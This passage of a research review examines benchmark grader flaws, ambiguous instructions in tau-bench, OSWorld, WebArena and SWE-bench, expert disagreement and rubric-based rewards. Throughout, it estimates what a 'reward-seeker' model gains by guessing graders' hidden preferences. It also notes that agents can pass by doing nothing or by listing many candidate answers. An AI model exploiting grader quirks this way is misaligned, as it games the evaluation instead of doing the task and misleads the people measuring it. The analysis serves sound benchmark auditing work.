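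The repairs barely changed the agents' overall ranking. The rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. That is reassuring for people who use the benchmark to compare models. But RL updates a model on each task separately, so a stable ranking wouldn't prevent the model from learning whatever a particular test happens to accept.

The researchers also applied their method to 34 randomly chosen tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. Their agents flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that 12 of them were defective. The reviewers also found defects the agents had missed, including a question with two plausible correct answers. Because the sample was random, the result isn't inflated by choosing tasks that models failed. But many of the tasks had been rewritten in a new format, which may have introduced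 errors.

### Customer-service policies with two readings

In τ-bench, from the AI company Sierra, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or online shop. The agent has to follow the business's written policy and uses software tools to change bookings or orders. The grader mainly compares the resulting database with an answer key.

Some answer keys are wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) describes a task in which the key calls for exchanging a product for the identical product, although the shop's policy requires a different version. Other tasks are underspecified. For example, a customer with several credit cards on file asks to "pay with the credit card." The agent could ask which card the customer means, but that doesn't help if the simulated customer's instructions don't include the answer.

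Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* contains only the other 26. It excludes tasks for ambiguity, but also for incorrect answer keys and references to flights on past dates.

It isn't always clear whether the instructions or the answer key is at fault. Under the airline's policy, an agent can offer a customer with a delayed flight a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one answer key, a customer who doesn't want to change or cancel anything still gets a certificate. Cuadron and colleagues consider this key an error. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, considers the clause ambiguous, since it could be a condition or just a description of the usual order of events.

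Cao looked for clauses like this in a later version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, and found 15 in the airline policy. They affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Three models attempted each task four times and succeeded in 37% of attempts on the affected tasks and 51% on the others.

| Model | Affected tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
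| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

Cao argues that the affected tasks are not just harder, because GPT-5, the strongest model on the other tasks, had the largest drop on them. Cao's explanation is that success depends on whether a model's usual way of resolving ambiguity happens to match the unstated preference of the person who wrote the answer key. But only seven tasks were affected, and Cao counted a task as affected only if at least one attempt had failed, which lowers the group's success rate even if the ambiguity had no effect.

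Two of the tasks show how hard the answer key can be to predict. The airline doesn't let customers change flights on a basic economy ticket, but it lets them upgrade the ticket. The policy is unclear on whether a customer can upgrade first and then change flights. When Sierra revised the benchmark, it allowed this in one task and ruled it out in the other. A model that always followed one reading would get one of the tasks wrong. Knowing whether the grader is generally strict or lenient wouldn't help, so a reward-seeker would have no advantage unless it knew something about the particular task.

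In its revision, Sierra added the missing information to each simulated customer's instructions and left the policy unchanged. Sierra says in its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement that the changes correct wrong answers and remove ambiguities, many of which outside researchers had reported. By Cao's count, the revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones.

Ambiguity in a policy doesn't always affect the reward. Cao found two unclear clauses in the online shop's policy, but neither affected any of the 114 shopping tasks. One leaves unclear whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. The shop's software rejects further changes to a modified order, so an agent can't act on the more permissive reading.

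### Faulty checkers in web and desktop tasks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, propose a checklist with two main questions: whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and whether the grader's verdict reflects what the agent achieved. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had problems on the first question and seven on the second.

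Many of these problems have nothing to do with unclear instructions. In the original τ-bench, the correct response to 38% of the airline tasks is to leave the database unchanged because the request breaks the rules. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, and so outscores an agent based on GPT-4o. In OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, 13 of 46 tasks in the Chrome browser no longer worked because websites had changed. An agent can exploit a faulty checker by doing nothing, and a changed website can make a task impossible, but neither problem favors a model that is better at guessing how an unclear request will be graded.

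Rejecting a correct answer because of its format is closer to a matter of the grader's taste. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's attempts at 165 tasks on simulated websites, such as an online shop and a discussion forum. They tested limits of 15 and 25 actions per task, each with and without written guidance. Across these four setups, the automatic checker accepted 26% to 31% of attempts. When people reviewed the failures, the success rate rose to between 35% and 38%, so the checker had rejected 16% to 25% of the successful attempts. Common reasons were strict formatting rules and changes to the website that the checker missed.

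The reviewers looked only at failed attempts, so they couldn't find wrong answers that the checker had accepted. Zhu and colleagues found some of these in WebArena, the larger benchmark the 165 tasks come from. For some tasks, its checker only tests whether the answer contains the right phrase, so an agent can pass by listing many possible answers. They estimate that such problems raise scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

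WebArena also has unclear instructions and errors in its answer keys. According to *WebChoreArena* (2025), which introduces a related benchmark, vague instructions often lead agents to give reasonable answers that the checker marks as failures. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on an agent that operates computers, reports correcting errors in 71 WebArena tasks, such as wrong prices and misspelled words. *WebArena Verified* audits all 812 tasks and revises the benchmark with clearer instructions and better checkers. For the one agent tested, the revision reduced wrongly rejected answers by about 11%, but this figure combines the effects of the clearer instructions and the better checkers.

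### When an instruction is clear to an expert

Epoch AI separated these causes more carefully in a review of OSWorld's 361 tasks. One researcher categorized every task and another checked a random sample. About 10% had serious errors, and many more had somewhat ambiguous instructions.

| Problem | What the instruction asks for | What the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | Align the first textbox on each of three slides | Only alignment of the text inside the box |
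| Instruction nobody could resolve | List unseen films from the "IMDB Top 30 list" | Films from a list the reviewers couldn't identify |
| Checker too strict | Show rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th | Only a search with both times set to noon |
| Checker too lax | Zoom out "a little bit" from 260% | Any reduction, even to 10% |
| Wrong answer key | Calculate a typical price from a table | 24.93, although the reviewers calculated 25.27 |

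The rental-car task has a clear instruction, but the grader expects a noon pickup, which nothing in the request suggests. A customer could reasonably want to collect the car at nine. The textbox task is less clear-cut. "Align" could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on two of the slides the first textbox is part of a group, so the instruction could refer to one box or several. One reviewer considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning correctly.

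Epoch AI couldn't say exactly how many tasks were ambiguous. It notes that people completed 72% of the tasks in the original version of OSWorld, which suggests that ambiguity affects no more than 28%. The 28% is better understood as a limit on how often ambiguity made people fail, because a task still counts as completed if someone correctly guesses what an unclear instruction means.

The reviewers also noticed that they considered fewer instructions fatally ambiguous when they were more familiar with the usual standards for that type of work, such as slides or code. Whether a preference can be inferred therefore depends partly on who reads the prompt. A model that learns these standards will guess correctly more often just by trying to help, which leaves less to gain from reward-seeking. But the standards would not help it infer that the rental-car checker requires noon.

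## Expert review and rubrics where tests do not settle quality

Tests check what a program does, not whether its code is readable, fits the rest of the project, or will be easy to change later. Experts who review finished work consider these qualities too, so comparing their verdicts with test results gives some idea of what the tests miss. But experts disagree with one another, in some fields more than ordinary annotators do, and giving them written criteria doesn't always help.

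### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of grading by tests and by expert review. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from four Claude models and GPT-5, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from people, though they might have recognized an old patch or a model's style.

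The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as the baseline for good work under these conditions and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% would have satisfied the maintainers. So the maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches, all of which passed.

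The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Baselines within that margin give adjusted gaps from about 16 to 30 points.

### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

For each rejection, the maintainer gave a main reason: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code quality was poor. Graded work rarely separates correctness from taste this directly.

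Simon Ritter of the software company Azul points out in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that patches rarely broke other code. Maintainers often cited poor quality when rejecting patches. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Those patches had passed the tests without solving the user's problem.

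Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, maintainers rejected many attempts only for poor quality that would previously have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality. This fits the earlier function-name example, in which more of the remaining verdicts depend on taste as a model makes fewer mistakes. GPT-5 had about as many passing patches as Claude Opus 4 (61 and 60), but its code quality was substantially worse. The two models would earn about the same reward from tests alone, but a maintainer would favor Claude Opus 4.

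Poor code quality is only partly a matter of taste. METR's category includes breaking a project's standards, which a programmer could often learn from the surrounding code, and wordy code, where opinions differ more. Ritter attributes many of these rejections to the maintainer's own view of good style.

The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. If every patch rated above 80% counts as accepted, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 35 points to 24. About a third of the rejected patches that had passed the tests were therefore near misses. Maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches but rated only about 15% below the cutoff, so roughly half of those rejections were near misses. METR takes this as a sign that the final decision is partly subjective. But a patch with a small bug can also be a near miss, so these ratings don't separate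 taste from correctness either.

These figures can give an upper limit on the taste share if a developer used the maintainers' decisions as the reward. Suppose that passing the tests counts as correct. With 58% of attempts correct and maintainers accepting 39% of those, the formula from the function-name example gives

(1 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.58 × 0.39) = 79%

The true share due to taste would be lower than 79%, because that figure includes functional errors that the tests missed and inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Like the Terminal-Bench estimate, it pools different models.

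The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect a strict reviewer, a demanding project or harder tasks. A model that reads a project's code can see its general standards but not how strict a particular reviewer is.

### One unfair rejection in 27 issues

In its main comparison, METR assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected valid work on only one issue, or 4%. By contrast, the audit OpenAI published a month earlier found serious flaws in at least 16% of the tasks in the same benchmark.

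Part of the difference comes from what each group was judging. The auditors assessed whether the tests were fair to a reasonable solution, while the maintainers decided whether they wanted a particular patch in their project. Since the maintainers accepted only 39% of passing AI patches and 68% of human ones, one accepted patch could represent as many as two or three working patches that the tests had wrongly rejected. That would raise the rate to 5–10% of issues.

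Even then, the audit's results suggest that maintainers should have accepted more than one patch. METR's models failed about 42% of their attempts. If 16% of tasks are flawed and nearly every attempt at them fails, those tasks would account for more than a third of all failures, or about ten of the 27 issues. Some of those patches would have had other faults, but maintainers should still have accepted several.

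The sample may be too small to settle this. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR didn't select the failing patches at random. They came from a pilot and a later check, and covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers may also have remembered how their project had fixed the issue and expected the same design. If so, they shared the preferences built into the tests, and their review would not reveal that the prompt omitted them.

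The review was also less thorough than a normal one in some ways. Maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests. The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor can revise a patch after feedback. METR suggests that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. If so, the models could already write code the maintainers would accept but didn't infer what the maintainers wanted.

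The tasks were also small. The human patches changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier study by METR (2025). Larger changes involve more design decisions, so they probably give a reviewer more to object to. In the earlier study, METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks, and they also counted inadequate tests and missing documentation as failures.

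### How often professionals agree

Other fields have no hidden tests to compare with, so the main evidence is how often experts agree. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from many occupations, had professionals compare finished work from their own field without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, checked its automatic grader against physicians' judgments of whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is unrelated to the graphic-design study of the same name, asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals.

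| Work | Verdict | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, professional work | Which piece is better | 71% | 0.42 |
| HealthBench, medical answers | Whether the answer meets a criterion | 78% | 0.38 |
| TASTE, all first judgments | Which proposal is better | 53% | 0.06 |
| TASTE, final benchmark | Which proposal is better | 77% | 0.54 |

The kappas are calculated from the published agreement and pass rates. GDPval's professionals spent over an hour per comparison on average, but agreed no more often than annotators typically do in ordinary preference datasets. An automated grader trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with each other.

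HealthBench's 78% agreement rate is only 13 points above chance. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variance in the physicians' verdicts, attributing 15.8% to the choice of criterion and only 2.4% to some physicians being more lenient than others. They compare the remaining 81.8% to noise in professional judgment. But their model has no separate term for how good each answer was, so this remainder also includes differences in quality that the physicians agreed on. Converting the disagreement rate into variance, as with preference labels, suggests that about 61% of the total comes from disagreement and inconsistency and the other 39% from verdicts that physicians share.

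Since differences in leniency explain so little, telling a model that a strict physician was grading it would hardly help. The model would have to predict how that physician would judge the particular answer.

Missing information made disagreement more likely. In a separate process, a group had labeled some conversations as lacking context or being ambiguously worded. The odds that physicians would disagree about these were 2.55 times as high as for conversations with no uncertainty. If physicians disagreed on 15% of the clear conversations, they would disagree on 31% of the unclear ones. Disagreement did not increase when the medicine itself was uncertain. This finding is useful to developers because they can add context to a prompt, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variance.

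Psychiatrists disagreed more consistently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot answers on eight factors. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when little of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40 that they cite. Disagreement was greatest on answers about suicide and self-harm.

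Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they attributed their ratings to different clinical approaches, which emphasized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is. But if one of them graded all the training data, the developer might mistake that person's approach for the profession's standard. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting compromise ignores the reasoning behind each approach.

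TASTE's 77% depends heavily on which judgments its creators kept. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two researchers in the other discussion. Agreement on pairs of proposals for the same prompt was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterward. It reached 68% only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

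The final benchmark uses only these confident judgments, and only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points. For its 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. The 77% applies only to pairs in which one researcher saw a clear winner, but a grader used in RL also has to score pairs without one, on which these researchers agreed little more often than chance.

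### How a rubric becomes a reward

If experts can't agree on overall quality, developers can ask narrower questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science. For each prompt, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

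reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. For a question about a cough that won't go away, a rubric might have an essential criterion (advise seeing a doctor), an important one (name common causes) and an optional one (suggest keeping a record of symptoms). An answer that meets all three earns 1.0, and one that misses only the optional criterion earns 1.7/2.0, or 0.85.

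Because GRPO rescales the scores in each group, the optional criterion can still determine the whole update if every answer meets the other two.

In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall when Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in several ways and compared the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

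| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the answer directly | 23.9% |
| Judge compares it with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

Training with rubrics clearly helped. The gap between 32.0% and 35.9% suggests that the reference answers contained requirements a capable language model hadn't inferred from the prompt. Some were probably medical facts, which are a matter of correctness. Others may have been incidental choices by whoever wrote the reference answer, which the rubric turned into requirements.

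*ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 rubric criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Because HealthBench grades with these rubrics, part of the improvement could come from learning what rubric writers tend to ask for. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where that knowledge helps little, rubric training improved the score by up to 7% relative to direct ratings, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. But the researchers trained separate models for medicine and science, so the difference in gains may have nothing to do with rubrics.

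Developers also use rubrics for tasks that already have a checkable answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. Such rubrics can correct a weakness in the tests, but they also make the reward depend on more than the answer.

### Whether written criteria remove ambiguity

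Experts can agree almost completely on whether work meets a factual criterion. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. *MKA* filtered its criteria to focus on factual, quantitative and structural requirements, so these figures don't cover matters of judgment.

HealthBench's criteria more often require judgment. A panel of three language models classified 70% of them as normative, meaning they concern what an answer should be like rather than whether it states a particular fact. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more normative wording, but the effect was very small, so more precise wording alone would probably not bring them close to 99.8%.

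A rubric also depends on who chooses its criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business questions and scored answers. Their rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two experts' counts differed by 3.6 on average. Only 46.7% of score pairs were within ten percentage points of each other. Yet the experts rated all the rubrics written by a language model acceptable or mainly acceptable. Experts can evidently accept a rubric that differs from the one they would have written, so their approval doesn't show that it is the only reasonable standard.

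Scores depend on who or what grades, even with a fixed rubric. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared language models with teaching assistants on 56 student projects, using 22 shared rubric items worth 100 points. On average, all seven models gave lower marks than the assistants, by 48 points for GPT-6 Sol and 6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models received a slightly different rubric and no report of whether the code ran, which may explain some of the gap.

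Uniform strictness doesn't affect GRPO, so training depends on how the judge ranks the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 marked projects 41 points lower than the teaching assistants did, but its marks had the highest correlation with theirs, at 0.74. Haiku's marks were much closer on average but had the lowest correlation, at 0.46. Opus would probably be the better grader if the goal is to match the teaching assistants' ranking.

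Rubrics can also make judges more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues had language models of several sizes choose between an answer approved by medical practitioners and a version of it that the researchers had altered. With a rubric, judges of every size picked the approved answer more often, and small judges improved most. But the test mainly measures whether judges notice the alterations, so it doesn't show whether a rubric would settle a choice between two good answers in different styles.

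If only the judge sees the rubric, the prompt is as underspecified as before. The question in the cough example doesn't mention a record of symptoms, so unless every medical rubric included that criterion, a model would have to guess when to meet it. A rubric, like a detailed annotation guideline, also makes the grader's preferences more consistent and easier to learn. It could therefore increase a reward-seeker's advantage even as it improves agreement among graders.

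Adding the criteria to the prompt would make them stated requirements, though a model may still not follow them. In TASTE, most models predicted the researchers' preferences better when they saw the scoring rubric. But models often focused on how well a proposal answered the prompt that had inspired it, despite the rubric's instruction not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though they tested only 18 pairs.

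### Criteria written by maintainers

FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition, combines tests with rubrics written by the people who maintain the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging the code. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

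The model receives a short task description and the project's guidelines for testing and style, but not the rubric. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because Cognition wants to measure whether a model can infer what the maintainer wants. A language model can adapt the tests to a solution's function names and error messages so that they don't reward arbitrary details. Each rubric's author also tries to write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and the rubric is too rigid if that solution fails.

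One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but these solutions scored zero. A blocker requires the whole message to go through the function, because a later change to the function could otherwise send the first line somewhere else and split the message.

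A careful programmer could have foreseen this, especially since the prompt says to use the function for every warning, so the preference is arguably inferable. Yet one of the strongest models of the time kept missing it. In the formula for the edge, a helpful model's chance of making the grader's choice (p) depends on what that model actually works out, which can be much less than a careful reader would. A reward-seeker might do better by thinking about what reviewers usually object to, but a helpful model might also do better by thinking harder about future changes to the code.

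Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on unstated requirements. Its "thoroughness" criteria cover requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the instructions and existing code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of a program and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This resembles the SymPy task that OpenAI's auditors considered unfair, except that Cognition expects the agent to find the second bug by reading the code.

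Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The new tasks also require larger changes, so the drops can't be attributed to unstated requirements alone. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found overlooked edge cases. Such oversights may also help explain why METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches.

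A second maintainer might have chosen different blockers for the same task. Lu and colleagues say they have no current plans to release the tasks, because models could then train on them. Without the tasks, outside auditors can't check which criteria a programmer could have inferred, as they did for SWE-bench. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

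## Experiments that remove or restore information in agent tasks

Adding the missing details to an unclear task shows how much their absence lowered the agent's performance. Several research teams have run the reverse experiment, deleting some details from a clear task and grading the agent's work by the original standard.

### What a drop in score measures

Suppose an agent gets 60% of the full reward with complete instructions and 40% after some details are deleted. For this agent and this grader, deleting the details lowered the reward by 20 percentage points. An agent that got the same details some other way, for instance by knowing the grader, could recover at most those 20 points.

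This fits the earlier formula for a reward-seeker's edge, in which a helpful model makes the grader's choice with probability p, a reward-seeker does so with probability q, and the wrong choice costs d. If complete instructions always lead to the grader's choice, deleting a detail costs d × (1 − p). The reward-seeker's advantage on that task is d × (q − p), which can't be larger because q is at most 1. Every task in these experiments has a deletion, so the limit for a whole training set also depends on the share of prompts with similar gaps (u):

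edge ≤ u × (score with complete instructions − score with details deleted)

If the drop is 20 points and a fifth of the training prompts have similar gaps, the edge is at most 4% of the full reward.

Knowing the grader's taste probably gives an agent a much smaller advantage than this limit, because many of the deleted details are facts. Removing the error message from a bug report makes the correct fix harder to find but doesn't change it, and an agent can't infer the message from the grader's taste. However, the limit covers only the details the researchers deleted. If hidden tests require a function name that even the complete instructions omit, the agent loses reward with both versions, so the comparison doesn't measure that loss.

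### Research questions with missing details

A deep research agent searches the web in many steps and then writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how three of these agents handle incomplete questions. To find out what people leave out, they collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers who used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work. When a junior researcher found an answer unsatisfactory, they rewrote the question and tried again.

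In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of these 176 first questions, 45% left out scope (such as a period or place), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference (such as a format or a basis for comparison).

GPT-5.4 mini then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks, producing 1,922 incomplete versions. Another language model scored the agents' answers against the original questions. The table gives the three agents' average score out of 100.

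| Benchmark | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | No precise terms | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 75 | 65 | 59 | 55 | 28 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 48 | 47 | 43 | 44 | 30 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 43 | 42 | 39 | 34 | 24 |

Preferences are the closest of these to taste, and removing them lowered scores by only about one point on two of the benchmarks. Either the agents guessed the missing preferences well or the graders rarely checked them, and in both cases a reward-seeker would have little to gain. The drop on ResearchQA was ten points, but it comes from 27 questions, because few questions there stated a preference.

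Scope and terminology matter more because they determine what the question is about. One question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Its answer was correct for the question it received, but the deletion left a requirement from the original prompt visible only to the grader. A model couldn't infer that requirement from the grader's general habits, because it would need to know what this particular rubric covered.

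Vaguer wording doesn't always lower the score. In a question about purifying biogas, GPT-5.4 mini replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent". DR Tulu still discussed the original materials, along with some others, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

The largest drops come from removing everything at once, but only 21% of the junior researchers' incomplete first questions lacked more than one kind of information. The rewritten questions sound natural. GPT-4o distinguished them from questions written by people with 58% accuracy in one test and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. But the rewrites may not omit the same details as real users do, and three researchers in technical fields are a narrow sample of users.

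Wen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini classify how the agents responded to missing information. Its labels matched human labels closely on a sample of 192 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. These are the results when all the removable information was missing, averaged over the three benchmarks according to their number of questions:

| Agent | Asked for clarification | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
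|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 1% | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1% | 10% | 89% |

In three of the four conditions, scores fell more for answers that stated an assumption than for answers that showed no awareness of the ambiguity, perhaps because agents state assumptions mainly when a question is very unclear.

The agents' search terms also changed, with fewer coming from the user's question and more coming from neither the question nor any document the agent had found. Wen and colleagues infer that the agents fill gaps with what they learned in training. DR Tulu's developers trained it with rubric-based RL, so the assumptions it fills gaps with might partly reflect what rubrics usually reward. If so, those assumptions helped little here, since DR Tulu lost 63% of its ResearchQA score when all the information was missing, about as much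 as the general-purpose GPT-5.4 (65%).

### Vague GitHub issues

Coding tasks allow a similar test with programs as graders. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, started with the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. A later version of the work calls the resulting benchmark Ambig-SWE. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of each issue, and agents attempted the tasks under three conditions:

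- **Full:** the agent sees the complete issue.
- **Hidden:** the agent sees only the summary.
- **Interaction:** the agent sees the summary and can question a simulated user who has the complete issue.

Claude 3.5 Haiku solved about 27% of the tasks when it could ask questions. This was 80% of its score with the complete issue and 74% more than its score with only the summary, which implies scores of about 34% and 15% in those two conditions. Having only the summary therefore cut its score by more than half, and asking questions recovered nearly two thirds of the loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reached 80% of its complete-issue score by asking questions, while two older open models, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54% of theirs.

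These summaries are much vaguer than most real issues. The researchers told GPT-4o to leave out so much that an agent couldn't solve the task, and on average the summaries kept less than 9% of the specific names and other entities in the original. But some real issues are just as brief. One SymPy issue contains little more than a request for a way to print a certain function in plain text.

The researchers also added the developers' discussion of the issue to the full condition, which an ordinary benchmark prompt doesn't include. Such discussions may settle details that the hidden tests check, so part of the drop could come from removing preferences that an ordinary prompt never states. In the interaction condition, the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which is a fact about the code rather than a preference of the grader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60% of the tasks on which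 it obtained this information and 38% of the others.

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives a better idea of how much of the loss comes from missing facts. The researchers divided the contents of issues into six categories and removed up to three categories from each issue. On 700 of these incomplete issues, the success rate of an agent based on the open model Seed OSS 36B fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used Shapley values, which divide credit among several factors, to estimate how strongly each category predicted success.

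| Category | Example of missing information | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 34% |
| Implementation details | Which functions to modify, and how | 18% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | The command that triggers it | 14% |
| Expected behavior | The correct return value | 11% |
| External references | Documentation for another library | 7% |

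Error messages, versions and steps to reproduce a bug are facts, and together make up about 65% of the importance. Choices between equally good solutions would mostly fall under implementation details or expected behavior, which make up 29%. If the 20-point drop divides in the same proportions, those two categories account for about 6 points. Such choices would account for less than that, since both categories also contain ordinary requirements. The estimate is rough because the categories' margins of error overlap and the method measures association rather than causation.

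### Longer tasks and details that agents can infer

The same method works for tasks that take an agent dozens or hundreds of steps. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) deleted goals, constraints, inputs or context from tasks in three benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete versions. The benchmarks were SWE-Bench Pro; MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

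| Benchmark | Model | Complete | Details deleted | Deleted, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 32 | 39 | 48% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62 | 34 | 40 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11% |
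| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81% |

The drop in average reward, which matters for RL, could be larger than the table suggests because the table counts the best of three attempts. If an agent guesses a missing detail correctly a third of the time, its average reward is 33%, but at least one of three attempts will succeed 70% of the time. However, the scores for complete instructions are high partly because the researchers chose MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro tasks that their reference models had already solved.

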